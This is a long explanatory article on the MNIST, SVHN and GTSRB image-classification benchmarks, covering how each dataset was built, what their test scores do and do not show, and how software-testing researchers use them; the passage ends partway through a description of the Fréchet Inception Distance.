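# The MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB image benchmarks and what their test scores show about a classifier

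## Three image datasets and the claims made from them

MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB are collections of small labelled images that researchers use to train and score image classifiers. MNIST (Modified National Institute of Standards and Technology) contains handwritten digits and is named after the US agency that supplied the original scans. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from Google Street View photographs of house numbers. GTSRB (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) contains pictures of road signs taken from a moving car. MNIST dates from the 1990s and the other two from 2011. The best classifiers now get nearly every test image right on all three, but new papers still use them. Many of these papers are by software-testing researchers who are more interested in whether a set of test images is good than in the classifier.

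### What a classifier is and what accuracy measures

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, each image is a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, 784 in all, each giving the brightness of one pixel, and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which pass the image's numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. Because the list of labels is fixed, a digit classifier that receives a picture of the letter A will still return a digit.

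A network's weights are set by training. The network processes a training set of images with known labels, a formula measures how far its scores are from the right answers, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes dozens. A network with enough weights can memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it classifies new ones. Researchers therefore keep back a test set of labelled images that play no part in training. Accuracy is the fraction of test images the classifier labels correctly, and the error rate is the fraction it gets wrong. Many researchers also hold out a validation set, which they use during development to choose settings such as the number of epochs.

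The case for trusting a test score is a sampling argument. Suppose the test images are a random draw from a large pool, and the classifier would get a fraction p of the whole pool right. Then its accuracy on n test images has expected value p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n), which is about a tenth of a percentage point for 10,000 images and an accuracy of 99 percent. The argument works for any kind of image and any kind of classifier, but the classifier must be fixed before anyone looks at the test images. That condition is harder to meet when thousands of papers tune their methods against the same 10,000 MNIST test digits.

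A test score also depends on the pool the test images are drawn from. If 5 percent of the test images are night images, a sign classifier that is always right by day and right half the time at night scores 97.5 percent. In a truck that passes 40 percent of its signs at night, the same classifier is right 80 percent of the time, even though the original score was measured correctly. A larger test set from the same pool would only have made the 97.5 percent figure more precise. A difference between the images a classifier learned from and the images it is later used on is usually called distribution shift.

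### The datasets and their best scores

As of December 2026, the datasets and the highest credible accuracies on them look like this:

| | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | handwritten digits | digits from house numbers | German traffic signs |
| Image size in pixels | 28×28, greyscale | 32×32, colour | 15×15 to 250×250, colour |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 43 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 73,257 (plus 531,131 optional extras) | 39,209 |
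| Test images | 10,000 | 26,032 | 12,630 |
| Best accuracy | 99.91% (2020) | 99.01% (2020) | 99.9% (2024) |
| Test images still wrong | 9 | about 258 | about 13 |

The MNIST record belongs to an ensemble, a group of simple networks that vote on each image. The SVHN record comes from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced a training method that looks for weights whose close neighbours also perform well. That network was trained on the standard set of 73,257 images plus all the extra ones, about 604,000 in total, so its score is not a fair comparison for a network trained only on the standard set. The GTSRB figure is from *Synset Signset Germany* by Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), first presented at a conference in 2024. They used the official split of the images and kept the best of three learning rates, which may have raised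 the score slightly. They also rounded to one decimal, so the true number of errors could be from 7 to 18. The GTSRB organisers' results page lists a top score of 99.71 percent and human performance of 98.84 percent.

Scores above 99.9 percent have been reported, but they are hard to trust, and it seems better not to rely on them. Ben Noureddine (2025), in *Handwritten digit recognition*, reports 99.97 percent on MNIST for a hybrid network, though the results section describes this as training and validation accuracy. The abstract also gives 99.90 percent for a plainer network, but that is its accuracy on the training images; it scored 99.23 percent on the test images. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Intelligence* (2025) reports 100 percent test accuracy on GTSRB. Its results section also gives a sign detector's precision as 100 percent, its recall as 98.0 percent and its F1-score as 0.80.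 The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it should be 0.99.

These datasets are saturated or close to it, because good classifiers all score so near 100 percent that few errors remain to tell them apart. MNIST reached this point first. *Survey on Computational Applications of Tensor Network Simulations* (2024) calls 99 percent on MNIST unchallenging, since the convolutional network LeNet-5 managed it in 1998. LeNet-5's error rate, 0.95 percent in the list that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reproduces, amounts to 95 wrong images. The record is now 9, so nearly three decades of progress amount to 86 fewer errors on this test set. SVHN has more room for improvement, with about 258 errors left, but some of those images have wrong or debatable labels, so no classifier can legitimately get them all right.

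### Three claims behind one number

Someone who quotes 99.9 percent on GTSRB may have any of these claims in mind:

- The classifier will do about as well on new images from the same source.
- It will do about as well on images from other sources or in other conditions.
- The test set would have exposed the classifier's faults.

The sampling argument supports the claim about the same source if the test images are roughly a random draw, which is partly untrue for these datasets. The claim is also modest. For GTSRB, "the same source" means 43 kinds of German sign, photographed with one recording set-up on the roads its makers happened to drive. Sielemann and colleagues' dataset of computer-generated signs covers 211 German classes, and Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled one with 454 categories from around the world. A classifier with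 only GTSRB's 43 labels will mislabel any sign that belongs to another category.

A benchmark score is at most a hint of how a classifier will perform on images from other sources or conditions. Zhao and colleagues warn that high benchmark accuracy need not carry over to real driving. *Synset Signset Germany* reports that a network with 99.9 percent accuracy on GTSRB got 77.1 percent on CATERED, a set of simulated traffic signs. It is unclear how much of that drop is due to the network, because a network trained on CATERED itself got only 86.1 percent there. Even so, the 9-point gap between the two networks is large, and the GTSRB score gave no indication of it.

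The claim about faults concerns the test set more than the classifier. Suppose a digit classifier misreads every 7 that has a bar through the stem, as many Europeans write it. If the test set has no barred sevens, the fault won't affect the score. If it has three in 10,000 images, the score will drop by only 0.03 percentage points, which nobody will notice. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Latent Space Class Dispersion* that high accuracy can create false trust, because it may mean only that the test images closely resemble the training images, leaving whole regions of the network's behaviour untested.

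A test set for estimating a classifier's average accuracy should contain rare images about as often as they occur in the world, while one for finding its faults should contain many of them. A set made up entirely of images the classifier gets wrong is very useful for fixing it, but the accuracy on that set would be zero, which doesn't show how often the classifier fails in use.

### Judging a test set

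Software engineers have long had to decide when a program has been tested enough. They use the term "test adequacy" for how well a set of tests would expose the faults a program may have. Since they cannot count unknown faults, they measure something else that should correlate with finding them.

Code coverage is the simplest such measure. It is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute, and it is used because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. If a function warns a driver whenever speed > 50, testing it at 30 and 70 runs both the branch that warns and the one that doesn't, so branch coverage is 100 percent.

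Mutation testing is a stricter check. The tester makes a mutant, which is a copy of the program with a small deliberate error, and sees whether any test fails. If > is changed to >= in the speed function, both tests still pass, although the mutant now warns a driver doing exactly 50. The tests miss this error despite full coverage, and adding 50 as a test value catches it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

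Neither measure transfers directly to a neural network. LeNet-5 runs practically every line of its program for any image, with the same multiplications and additions in the same order, so a single picture of a 4 gives about 100 percent code coverage. Only the numbers change between images, and the network's behaviour depends on tens of thousands of weights that no programmer wrote. This also makes it awkward to inject a fault, because the weights contain no > to change to >=, and altering a few of them after training doesn't imitate any error a person would make. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues follow earlier work in putting the faults in the training setup, where people do make errors, such as wrong labels on some of the training images, a badly chosen learning rate or a missing layer. Each mutant is then a new network that has to be trained.

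Another difference is that the speed function has a specification, so a tester can work out the right answer at 50 or at 5,000. For an image classifier, the only standard is the judgement of a person looking at the picture, so every new test image needs a label.

Testing researchers have proposed substitutes for code coverage. Neuron coverage counts the neurons (the individual units in each layer) that the test images activate strongly, rather than the lines of code that run. Surprise adequacy measures how far an image's internal activations lie from those of the training images. Latent space class dispersion, which Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a simpler distance measure. Researchers dispute how well any of these tracks real faults. The 2025 paper describes neuron coverage as generally considered ineffective, but Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) still included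 it among the seven criteria they compared in *FuzzInsight*.

### Why testing researchers keep using them

Researchers probably use these small datasets mainly because computing is expensive. For one study of three classifiers, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues trained 129 mutants, for 50 epochs each on MNIST and 100 on SVHN and GTSRB. *FuzzInsight* covers 84 set-ups of an automatic search for images that a network gets wrong, and a search with its slowest coverage measure took over two days on average. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark of everyday photographs, has about twenty times as many images as MNIST, and at the usual size each image has about 190 times as many pixel values. Few university groups could afford to run such experiments on ImageNet.

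Familiarity also influences which datasets and networks researchers use. By Ben Noureddine's figures, more than 4,000 papers used MNIST within four years. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) picked its classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet partly because testing researchers already used them widely, and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reused networks from an earlier study. Both papers treat MNIST and SVHN as the easier datasets. Sharing networks makes results comparable, but it also keeps old and rather weak networks in use. In *DeepGD* (2023), a study of how to pick the test images most worth labelling, LeNet-5 gets 88 percent on SVHN, misclassifying about 3,100 images, compared with 258 for the record holder. The network in the 2025 dispersion study reached 92.83 percent. The best classifiers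 have saturated SVHN, but much of the testing literature studies far weaker ones. A method that easily finds faults in an 88 percent network may find them less easily in a 99 percent one.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposes a way to check a network's prediction against the most similar training images. Papernot and McDaniel tested it on all three datasets, with underlying networks that scored 99.2 percent on MNIST, 90.6 on SVHN and 93.4 on GTSRB. Because MNIST has artifacts such as redundant features, they used it as a "unit test" for their implementation. In software, a unit test is a small, quick check that one component works at all, which programmers run early because it makes failures easy to find. A new method that fails on MNIST probably has a mistake in its code, and success there is a reason to try it on SVHN.

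## How MNIST was made and what its test set contains

MNIST's makers mixed digits from two handwriting collections that NIST had gathered to test machines for reading census forms, then shrank the images. Some of these steps still affect test scores, and until 2019 nobody knew exactly what all of them were.

### The forms and the people who filled them in

Around the time of the 1990 census, NIST collected handwriting on a one-page form. People copied printed digits and letters into boxes and wrote out the preamble to the US Constitution. Each form had room for 130 digits. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that 2,100 of the Census Bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers returned one. Another 500 forms came from maths and science students at a high school, who filled them in as a short class exercise. Wilkinson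 and colleagues suspected that the field workers who replied were the more motivated ones, and that the students were closer to ordinary people filling in a census form.

A program then cut the forms into single characters. Wilkinson, Garris and Geist (1992) explain in *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* that the version NIST used on the employees' forms cut 11.2 percent of the characters wrongly and could not separate characters that touched. One laboratory worker spent about six months looking at every image, correcting its label or throwing it out where necessary. For the students' forms, NIST had a newer cutting program and a recognition system that proposed labels, which people checked on screens of up to 1,024 images with the same proposed label. This was much faster, but an unclear 9 on a screen full of 4s can easily pass for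 a 4. MNIST inherited these labels, and a few of them are wrong.

In 1992 NIST sent the employee characters to 29 organisations as optional training data and then sent the student characters as a test. About half of the systems got fewer than 5 percent of the digits wrong. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, recall that many competitors were upset because they had got under 1 percent wrong on images held back from the training data but did much worse on the test.

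Patrick Grother of NIST measured the gap in a chapter of the conference report. Grother took 500 writers from each collection and trained a simple classifier, which labels a digit by its similarity to the training digits, on 450 writers from one collection. Its error rates on digits by other writers were:

| | Tested on employee digits | Tested on student digits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on employee digits | 1.7% | 6.8% |
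| Trained on student digits | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The classifier trained only on employee digits made four times as many errors on student digits as on employee digits. The one trained on student digits did about equally well on both, so the student digits seem to be more varied.

It is less clear that the writers explain the gap in difficulty. NIST got 53,449 digits from the employees and 58,646 from the students, out of a possible 65,000 on each group's 500 forms. The employee count is lower because the older program that cut out their digits failed more often. If the digits it lost were the awkward ones, that is part of why the employee collection is clean. Grother also found that for letters neither collection was clearly harder, which counts against the writers as the explanation.

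### Re-mixing the writers and shrinking the images

LeCun's group, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted a benchmark for comparing learning methods. Most of their methods adjusted the number of free parameters in a classifier to suit the training data, which only makes sense if the test data are of the same kind. NIST's split broke that assumption, so they made a new one. The recipe went like this:

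1. Divide the 500 students into two groups of 250. Put one group's digits in the training set and the other's in the test set, which gives nearly 30,000 digits each.
2. Fill the training set up to 60,000 with employee digits, starting from the first image in NIST's file. Fill the test set up to 60,000 with employee digits from image 35,000 onwards.
3. Scale each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions. NIST's images were 128 by 128 pixels and purely black and white, and the shrinking produces the greys.
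4. Place the digit in a 28 by 28 grid so that its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, is in the middle.
5. Use only 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits.

No writer appears in both the training set and the test set, because of the gap between the two starting points in the employee file. LeCun, Cortes and Burges write in *The MNIST Database*, the web page from which most people got the data, that they made sure of this. This is a strength, since a classifier can't score well on the test by having learned the test writers' handwriting during training.

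The last step, cutting the test set from 60,000 images to 10,000, was probably done for convenience. Yadav and Bottou (2019) suggest in *Cold Case* that 60,000 test images may have been annoyingly slow to process on the computers of the time. The cut made scores less precise. At 99 percent accuracy, the standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points on 10,000 images and would have been about 0.04 on 60,000.

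The re-mixing made MNIST better for comparing learning methods but worse for predicting how well a classifier would read new people's digits. NIST's original split happened to test classifiers on a different population from the one they were trained on, and most did worse as a result. MNIST's test digits come from the same two groups as its training digits, in about the same proportions, so its scores can't reveal that problem. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that such a mismatch can happen in real use and advised tuning a recogniser to the kind of data it is likely to receive.

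### Rebuilding the lost steps

The written recipe for MNIST specifies precisely which digits to choose but leaves out details of the image processing, such as how to crop the scans, handle stray specks, compute the greys and round the centre of mass to a whole pixel. Yadav and Bottou tried to reconstruct the process from the finished images, partly to recover the 50,000 test digits that had never been distributed. Bottou had worked with LeCun's group in 1994, but the dataset already existed by then.

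Following the recipe for choosing digits gave a training set with one zero too many and one eight too few. The recipe also puts the number of student digits at 58,527, but there are 58,646.

Yadav and Bottou's one good lead on the image processing was an old piece of code from the same laboratory, which shrinks images in an unusual way, by computing exactly how much each small pixel overlaps each large one. Their first attempt with it produced images that behaved like MNIST in experiments, but they could not reliably tell which rebuilt digit corresponded to which original, because thousands of handwritten digits look alike. They began to solve this by finding the palest zero in each set, which was the same zero, and adjusting the centring and shrinking until its grey edge pixels matched in both versions.

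Yadav and Bottou could then match digits by distance, which they measured as the square root of the summed squared differences in brightness across the 784 pixels. They allowed for a shift of one pixel in case the centring was wrong. Pairing every original with its nearest rebuilt digit could give two originals the same partner, so they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. They looked at the worst pairs, worked out what the original code must have done differently, changed their own code and ran the matching again. The extra zero turned out to be a duplicate that MNIST's makers had noticed and removed.

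The final version is called QMNIST. Of its 60,000 training images, 59,853 align with the MNIST originals without any shift. The other 147 are off by one pixel because their centre of mass is so close to a pixel boundary that a tiny error moves it across. Once these are shifted back, no pixel in any training image differs from the original by more than 3 brightness levels out of 255. The median Euclidean distance between an image and its original is 8.7, equivalent to 76 of the 784 pixels being wrong by one level.

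Yadav and Bottou used only training images for all this adjustment, so the test images provide a fair check. A version of LeNet-5 trained on MNIST had an error rate of 0.82 percent on the official test images and 0.81 percent on the rebuilt ones. The reconstruction isn't perfect. MNIST has many more pixels with the value 128 than QMNIST does, and Yadav and Bottou could not think of a plausible reason. But it is close enough to trace every MNIST digit to the person who wrote it. (On the 50,000 recovered digits, classifiers do slightly worse than on the official 10,000.)

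### Who wrote the 10,000 test digits

The first 5,001 test images are student digits, apparently selected at random from those written by the 250 students assigned to the test set. The remaining 4,999 are digits written by only 48 employees, in the order in which NIST stored them. The test set has an average of about 104 digits per employee and 20 per student. Yadav and Bottou describe the employee digits as very clean and say they contribute little to the total error.

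The first 5,000 test images are the harder ones, written by students, and the last 5,000 are the cleaner ones from NIST's training collection. Yadav and Bottou traced the individual images and found this order, but LeCun and colleagues' web page gives the reverse. A researcher who tests on only the first 1,000 images to save time is therefore using only student digits, and will probably see a higher error rate than on the full set. Anyone who follows the web page and uses the last 5,000 images as a harder test will be using the easier half.

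An MNIST score is an average of two quite different scores, one on students' digits and one on employees' digits, which count equally because the makers chose to weight them that way. LeNet-5 made 95 errors in 1998, for a published error rate of 0.95 percent. If nearly all of those errors were on student digits, its error rate was close to 1.9 percent on the students and close to zero on the employees, so the published figure is not the error rate for either group. In that case, the same network would have scored about 98.1 percent on a test set made up only of student digits.

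Before the 1992 conference, a person at NIST labelled 10,000 student digits at about two per second and got 1.57 percent wrong. LeNet-5 got 0.95 percent wrong on the full MNIST test set, but it may well have done worse than the person on student digits alone. The comparison is rough because the images were not the same and the person was working quickly.

The small number of employees also matters because the sampling argument for trusting a test score assumes independent draws, and 104 digits written by one person are far from independent. Yadav and Bottou raise this worry but mostly dismiss it, since errors on these digits are rare. That seems right for estimating accuracy but is less reassuring for finding a classifier's faults. Half of the test images show the writing habits of just 48 people, nearly all of them neat.

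The training set has a similar structure, with 29,050 student digits and 30,950 employee digits. Each form has about 107 digits, so the employee digits come from roughly 290 people, and the web page's figure of approximately 250 writers seems to cover only the students. Through most of the file, student digits in random order alternate with employee digits in storage order. Networks train on small batches of images, and about half of a batch of consecutive MNIST images is likely to come from a single employee. Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling the images before training.

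### Two faults in the image processing

Because of a rounding error in the centring step, the average MNIST digit's centre of mass is half a pixel from the middle of the grid. The offset is too small to notice by eye, but the training and test images share it, and a network's weights adapt to it. Yadav and Bottou found that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the official test set, though they did not report how much worse.

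A researcher who fixed the mistake would therefore get a lower score for a classifier that may be no worse at reading digits, because part of the score depends on matching a rounding error from the early 1990s. The error could also cause trouble outside the benchmark. If a programmer trains a network on MNIST and then centres new scans correctly, the digits will be half a pixel away from their position in the training images. This would probably reduce accuracy too, although Yadav and Bottou report only the opposite case. The test set can't reveal the problem because all its images have the same offset.

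MNIST centres each digit by its centre of mass, but a digit can also be centred by the smallest rectangle that encloses it. The two placements differ for a 6, because most of its ink is near the bottom and centring by mass pushes it up. LeCun and colleagues note that methods which compare images directly, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, have lower error rates when the digits are centred by rectangle, and they ask researchers to report it if they do this. A method's rank on MNIST therefore depends partly on how well it suits centring by mass.

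The other, fainter fault comes from a factor of 0.99 in the shrinking code, which leaves regularly repeating patterns in the dark areas of thick strokes. The spacing of the pattern depends on the digit's size before shrinking, so in principle a network could recover that size, which scaling every digit to the same box is supposed to remove. There is no evidence that any network does this, and the patterns may be too weak to matter. Still, when a classifier makes only 9 errors on 10,000 images, it is hard to rule out that a few of its correct answers depend on details like this.

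### What the images leave out

The preparation of MNIST removed most of what makes digits hard to read outside a laboratory. NIST's black and white images do not show the colour of the pen or the texture of the paper. The cutting program removed neighbouring digits, and digits that it could not separate never entered the collection. People discarded images that they could not recognise. Scaling and centring removed differences in size and position.

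Before MNIST, LeCun and colleagues used 9,071 digits that a program had cut from handwritten zip codes on US mail. In about 2 percent of the test images, the program had left in stray ink or cut off an important part of the digit, so a fragment of a 7 could look like a mislabeled 1. They deliberately kept these images in the test set, although this limited the accuracy that any classifier could reach. A system that reads real mail has to deal with such images, but MNIST contains hardly any, so even a score of 99.9 percent on it doesn't show that a classifier can handle them. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in their conference report that machines were approaching human performance on digits that had already been separated, but they warned against extrapolating from that to unconstrained writing.

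The range of handwriting is also narrow, since everyone in MNIST was either a US census employee or a student at an American high school. Barred sevens, which the students wrote far more often than the employees did, show how differences in handwriting can hurt a classifier. Kodak entered two versions of its system in the 1992 test, identical except that one had barred sevens added to its training images. The addition cut the error rate on the student digits from 4.7 to 4.1 percent. A habit that is common in another country but rare in both American groups would have no such effect on an MNIST score, whether or not the classifier could read it. Corrupted versions of MNIST, which add noise, blur and similar damage to the test images, make the test harder but don't add new writers.

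### Harder sets from the same forms

NIST now distributes its whole collection, with forms from 3,600 writers and about 810,000 single characters, as Special Database 19. MNIST uses 70,000 of those characters. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, converted all of them to MNIST's format, letters included, so that researchers could swap the new data in without changing their code. Their reason was that several groups had passed 99.7 percent on MNIST, a level at which they thought the labels themselves were open to question. EMNIST comes in several versions:

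| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Difference from MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | |
| QMNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 60,000 | recovers the full test set |
| EMNIST Digits | 10 | 240,000 | 40,000 | more digits, equal numbers of each |
| EMNIST Balanced | 47 | 112,800 | 18,800 | adds letters, merges similar capitals and small letters |
| EMNIST By_Class | 62 | 697,932 | 116,323 | adds letters, keeps capitals and small letters apart |

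EMNIST's processing differs slightly from MNIST's. Cohen and colleagues blur each character, cut out the rectangle around it, place that in the centre of a square, add an empty border of two pixels and shrink the result to 28 by 28. Because they centre the rectangle, EMNIST shouldn't have MNIST's half-pixel offset. A network trained on MNIST may do worse on EMNIST's digits because of these processing differences, regardless of how the digits were written.

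Adding letters makes the task harder, and some of the added difficulty can't be overcome. Once a program has scaled every character to the same size, a capital O and a small o can be the same image. The Balanced version merges that pair and 14 others, but it still has separate classes for the digit 0 and the letter O, and for 1 and I. Many people write these identically, so only context could tell them apart. The correct label depends on what the form asked for, so even a very good classifier can't reach 100 percent.

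EMNIST also keeps most of MNIST's omissions. According to the 2018 survey of related datasets in *Morpho-MNIST*, MNIST, EMNIST and QMNIST all go back to the same NIST source, so none of them has colour, a background or neighbouring digits. Cohen and colleagues made EMNIST by pooling NIST's training and test characters and drawing new sets at random, which they describe as MNIST's method. But MNIST's makers divided the students' digits by writer. If the EMNIST draw was over single characters, as the description suggests, the same person's 4s can be in both the training set and the test set. That could make EMNIST easier than MNIST in this respect, and a high score would be weaker evidence that a classifier can read a new person's handwriting.

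## How SVHN was made and how its training and test images differ

SVHN's images keep the colour, shadow, blur, wall texture and pieces of neighbouring digits that MNIST's makers removed. They come from Google Street View. Google can use a building's number and the position of the vehicle that photographed it to place the address on a map more accurately than by guessing from the addresses on either side. Netzer, Wang and colleagues collected the digits to train and test one part of Google's number-reading system (*Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, 2011). They also hoped SVHN would replace MNIST as a benchmark, because programs had already reached about human accuracy on MNIST.

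### From street photographs to square crops

Netzer and colleagues downloaded a very large number of Street View images from cities in various countries and ran a house-number detector over them. The detector slides a window across an image and scores how much each position resembles a house number. A high threshold on that score returns mostly real numbers but misses the odd-looking ones. They set the threshold low because they wanted a varied sample that depended as little as possible on the detector's quirks. As a result, 99 percent of the patches that people then checked contained no house number. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, discarded these patches, typed in the digits of the real numbers and drew a box around each digit. A number entered the dataset only if two workers had transcribed it correctly.

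The dataset comes in two formats. One keeps the whole house-number picture, with a box marked around each digit. The other, which most classifier papers use, has one digit per image at 32 by 32 pixels. Digits are usually taller than they are wide, so the makers widened each box to a square before resizing it to avoid stretching the digit. The wider box also includes whatever is beside the digit. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* gives an example, a picture of the number 69 in which both digits are 32 pixels tall, 12 or 13 pixels wide and one pixel apart. A 32-pixel square centred on the 6 also contains about 70 percent of the 9. The right label is 6 only because the 6 is in the middle, so a classifier has to learn to ignore a readable digit next to it.

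Resizing also changes how much detail is left. The digits were between 9 and 403 pixels tall in the original pictures, with a median of 28, so more than half of the crops are enlargements, and some are very blurred.

The makers divided the dataset into three parts:

| | Training | Test | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit crops | 73,257 | 26,032 | 531,131 |
| House-number pictures | 33,402 | 13,068 | 202,353 |
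| Digits per picture | 2.19 | 1.99 | 2.62 |
| Detector threshold | low | low | much higher |

The 26,032 test digits come from only 13,068 pictures. Digits from the same picture share paint, light and blur, so a classifier that fails on one is more likely to fail on another. At 99 percent accuracy, the standard deviation of the score would be 0.06 percentage points for 26,032 independent images and 0.09 for 13,068. The actual standard deviation is probably between the two.

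House numbers in the test set also have noticeably fewer digits on average than those in the training set, and the difference in the table is larger than a random split of one pool of pictures would produce. Netzer and colleagues give no rule for the split and write only that both sets came from a large number of Street View images.

### Which digits got in

SVHN contains only numbers that the detector found. The low threshold reduces this problem, but a number that scored below it, perhaps because it ran vertically or had ivy over it, is in neither the training set nor the test set. The requirement for two correct transcriptions also removes numbers that people could not read. A test score therefore doesn't measure how well a classifier reads either kind of number.

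There is some evidence that SVHN images are easier to read than Street View house numbers in general. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained networks to read whole house numbers, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was. Their best network scored 96.03 percent on SVHN. A similar network, trained and tested on Google's internal collection of tens of millions of numbers from more than 12 countries, scored 91 percent. Some of the gap comes from the internal collection's worse labels and from numbers that include letters, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much harder the images are.

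The digits are also unevenly distributed. The digit 1 makes up 19 to 20 percent of the training and test images, and 9 only about 6 percent. This is probably because street numbering starts at 1, so nearly every street has a 10 and an 11 but many never reach 90. A program that answered 1 every time would score almost 20 percent. Misreading one in ten 1s lowers a classifier's score by about 2 percentage points, while misreading one in ten 9s lowers it by about 0.6.

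### The extra images

To get half a million more digits without paying people to sift through so many empty patches, Netzer and colleagues raised the detector's threshold considerably. The share of returned patches that were real house numbers rose fivefold, but the detector found only about half as many of the house numbers present. The extra images are the ones the detector scored highest, and they describe these images as somewhat less difficult.

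Easy images still help a lot in training. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, proposed training on randomly distorted copies of the images, and they tested the idea on SVHN with and without the extra set. The accuracies below are for the same design of network, a Wide-ResNet-28-10:

| | Training set only | Training and extra sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.9% | 98.5% |
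| With RandAugment | 98.3% | 99.0% |

Adding the extra set to ordinary training cut the errors from about 810 to 390, while RandAugment without the extra set cut them to about 440. The additional data therefore helped slightly more than the new method. When one method is trained on all the data and its rival only on the small set, the difference between their scores may come from the data.

Some papers compare networks trained with the extra images to networks trained without them. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) describes training on both the training set and the extra images as standard procedure, following the method used for Wide ResNet. *Lets keep it simple* (2016) ranks its own network, trained without the extra images, in the same table as Wide ResNet, which was trained with them. Its network had 1.79 percent error and Wide ResNet had 1.64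 percent. Its network may well be the better design, but the table can't settle that because the training data differ.

For networks trained on both the main and extra sets, the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, which produced the 99.01 percent record, lowered the error rate from 1.14 to 0.99 percent, or by about 39 images. *FAM* (2023) tried a related method and did not match those error rates, but it left out the extra images for lack of time, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method. Without the extra set, Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Ctrl-A*, got 98.33 percent from a Wide-ResNet-28-10, about the same as RandAugment in 2019. An accuracy of 98.3 percent on SVHN is strong for a network trained without the extra images but mediocre for one trained with them.

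Some researchers use the extra images for testing instead. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) treats them as an out-of-distribution test, meaning a test on images unlike the training ones, and reports that its method does best there. But the extra images differ from the training images mostly in being easier, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a classifier can cope with harder conditions.

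### The 98 percent human figure

Netzer and colleagues put human accuracy on the test set at 98.0 percent, when their best classifier had 90.6. The way they arrived at the human figure doesn't support the claim that classifiers now read house numbers better than people do, even though the current record is a full point higher.

The human readers were a few of the paper's authors, who looked at single cropped digits at the original resolution, without the rest of the house number. In one part, they judged only images that their best classifier had got wrong. They read 82 percent of these correctly when the digit was up to 25 pixels tall, 90 percent at 26 to 50 pixels, 96 percent at 51 to 75 and all of the taller ones. Most of their mistakes came from blur or from taking background for a digit. If the margins they give, between 1 and 2 points, are standard deviations, they would fit roughly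 400 images in each size group. Because the classifier had failed on all of these images, the results can't be used as human accuracy on the whole test set.

For the test set in general, they report human accuracy of 98.0 percent, without a margin of error or sample size. If the readers saw 200 images, the standard deviation would be 1 percentage point, as large as the gap between people and the record. With 1,000 images it would be 0.4 points, and the record would be ahead of these particular readers, but the best scores without the extra set would not be clearly ahead.

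The comparison is also uneven because Netzer and colleagues saw the digits at full resolution, while the classifiers got 32 by 32 pixels, which favours the people on large digits. On the other hand, the workers who made the labels saw the whole house number, and Netzer and colleagues didn't. A worker could compare a smudge that might be a 3 or an 8 with a clear 8 beside it in the same typeface. Netzer and colleagues add in a footnote that people reading whole house numbers get close to 100 percent. That figure is partly circular, since a number needed two correct human transcriptions to be included in the dataset.

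Goodfellow and colleagues also give 98 percent as the accuracy of Google's human operators, but their figure is for whole house numbers rather than single digits. They use it as the standard a network must meet before its answers go on a map. Their network met it by declining to answer on the 4.36 percent of SVHN pictures where it was least confident. A person who reads 98 percent of two-digit numbers correctly gets about 99 percent of the single digits right, if the mistakes are independent. By that measure the record matches human accuracy, although nobody measured the operators on SVHN's own test images.

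Wrong labels also make SVHN scores harder to interpret. *Multi-Class Multi-Instance Count Conditioned Adversarial Image Generation* (2021), which used SVHN's pictures of full house numbers, mentions frequent incorrect labels but doesn't count them. If only 0.5 percent of the test labels were wrong, that would be 130 images, half as many as the record holder gets wrong. A classifier that is said to beat people on SVHN has at most been shown to agree with the labels more often than a few researchers did when they looked at isolated digits.

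### The mismatch between training and test images

*Dynamic Capacity Networks* (Almahairi, Ballas and colleagues, 2015) gave the first warning that SVHN's parts don't match, based on the uncropped images. In most of the extra images, the digits are well centred with little around them, while the test images have more clutter and the number's position varies more. Other researchers had avoided this difficulty by using the bounding boxes to crop all the images.

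Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that a mismatch remains even between the cropped digits of the ordinary training set and the test set. They measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers normally use to compare computer-generated images with real ones. It works like this:

1. Feed both sets of images to Inception, a network already trained on ImageNet, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer. Each image becomes a vector that reflects shapes and textures more than exact pixels.
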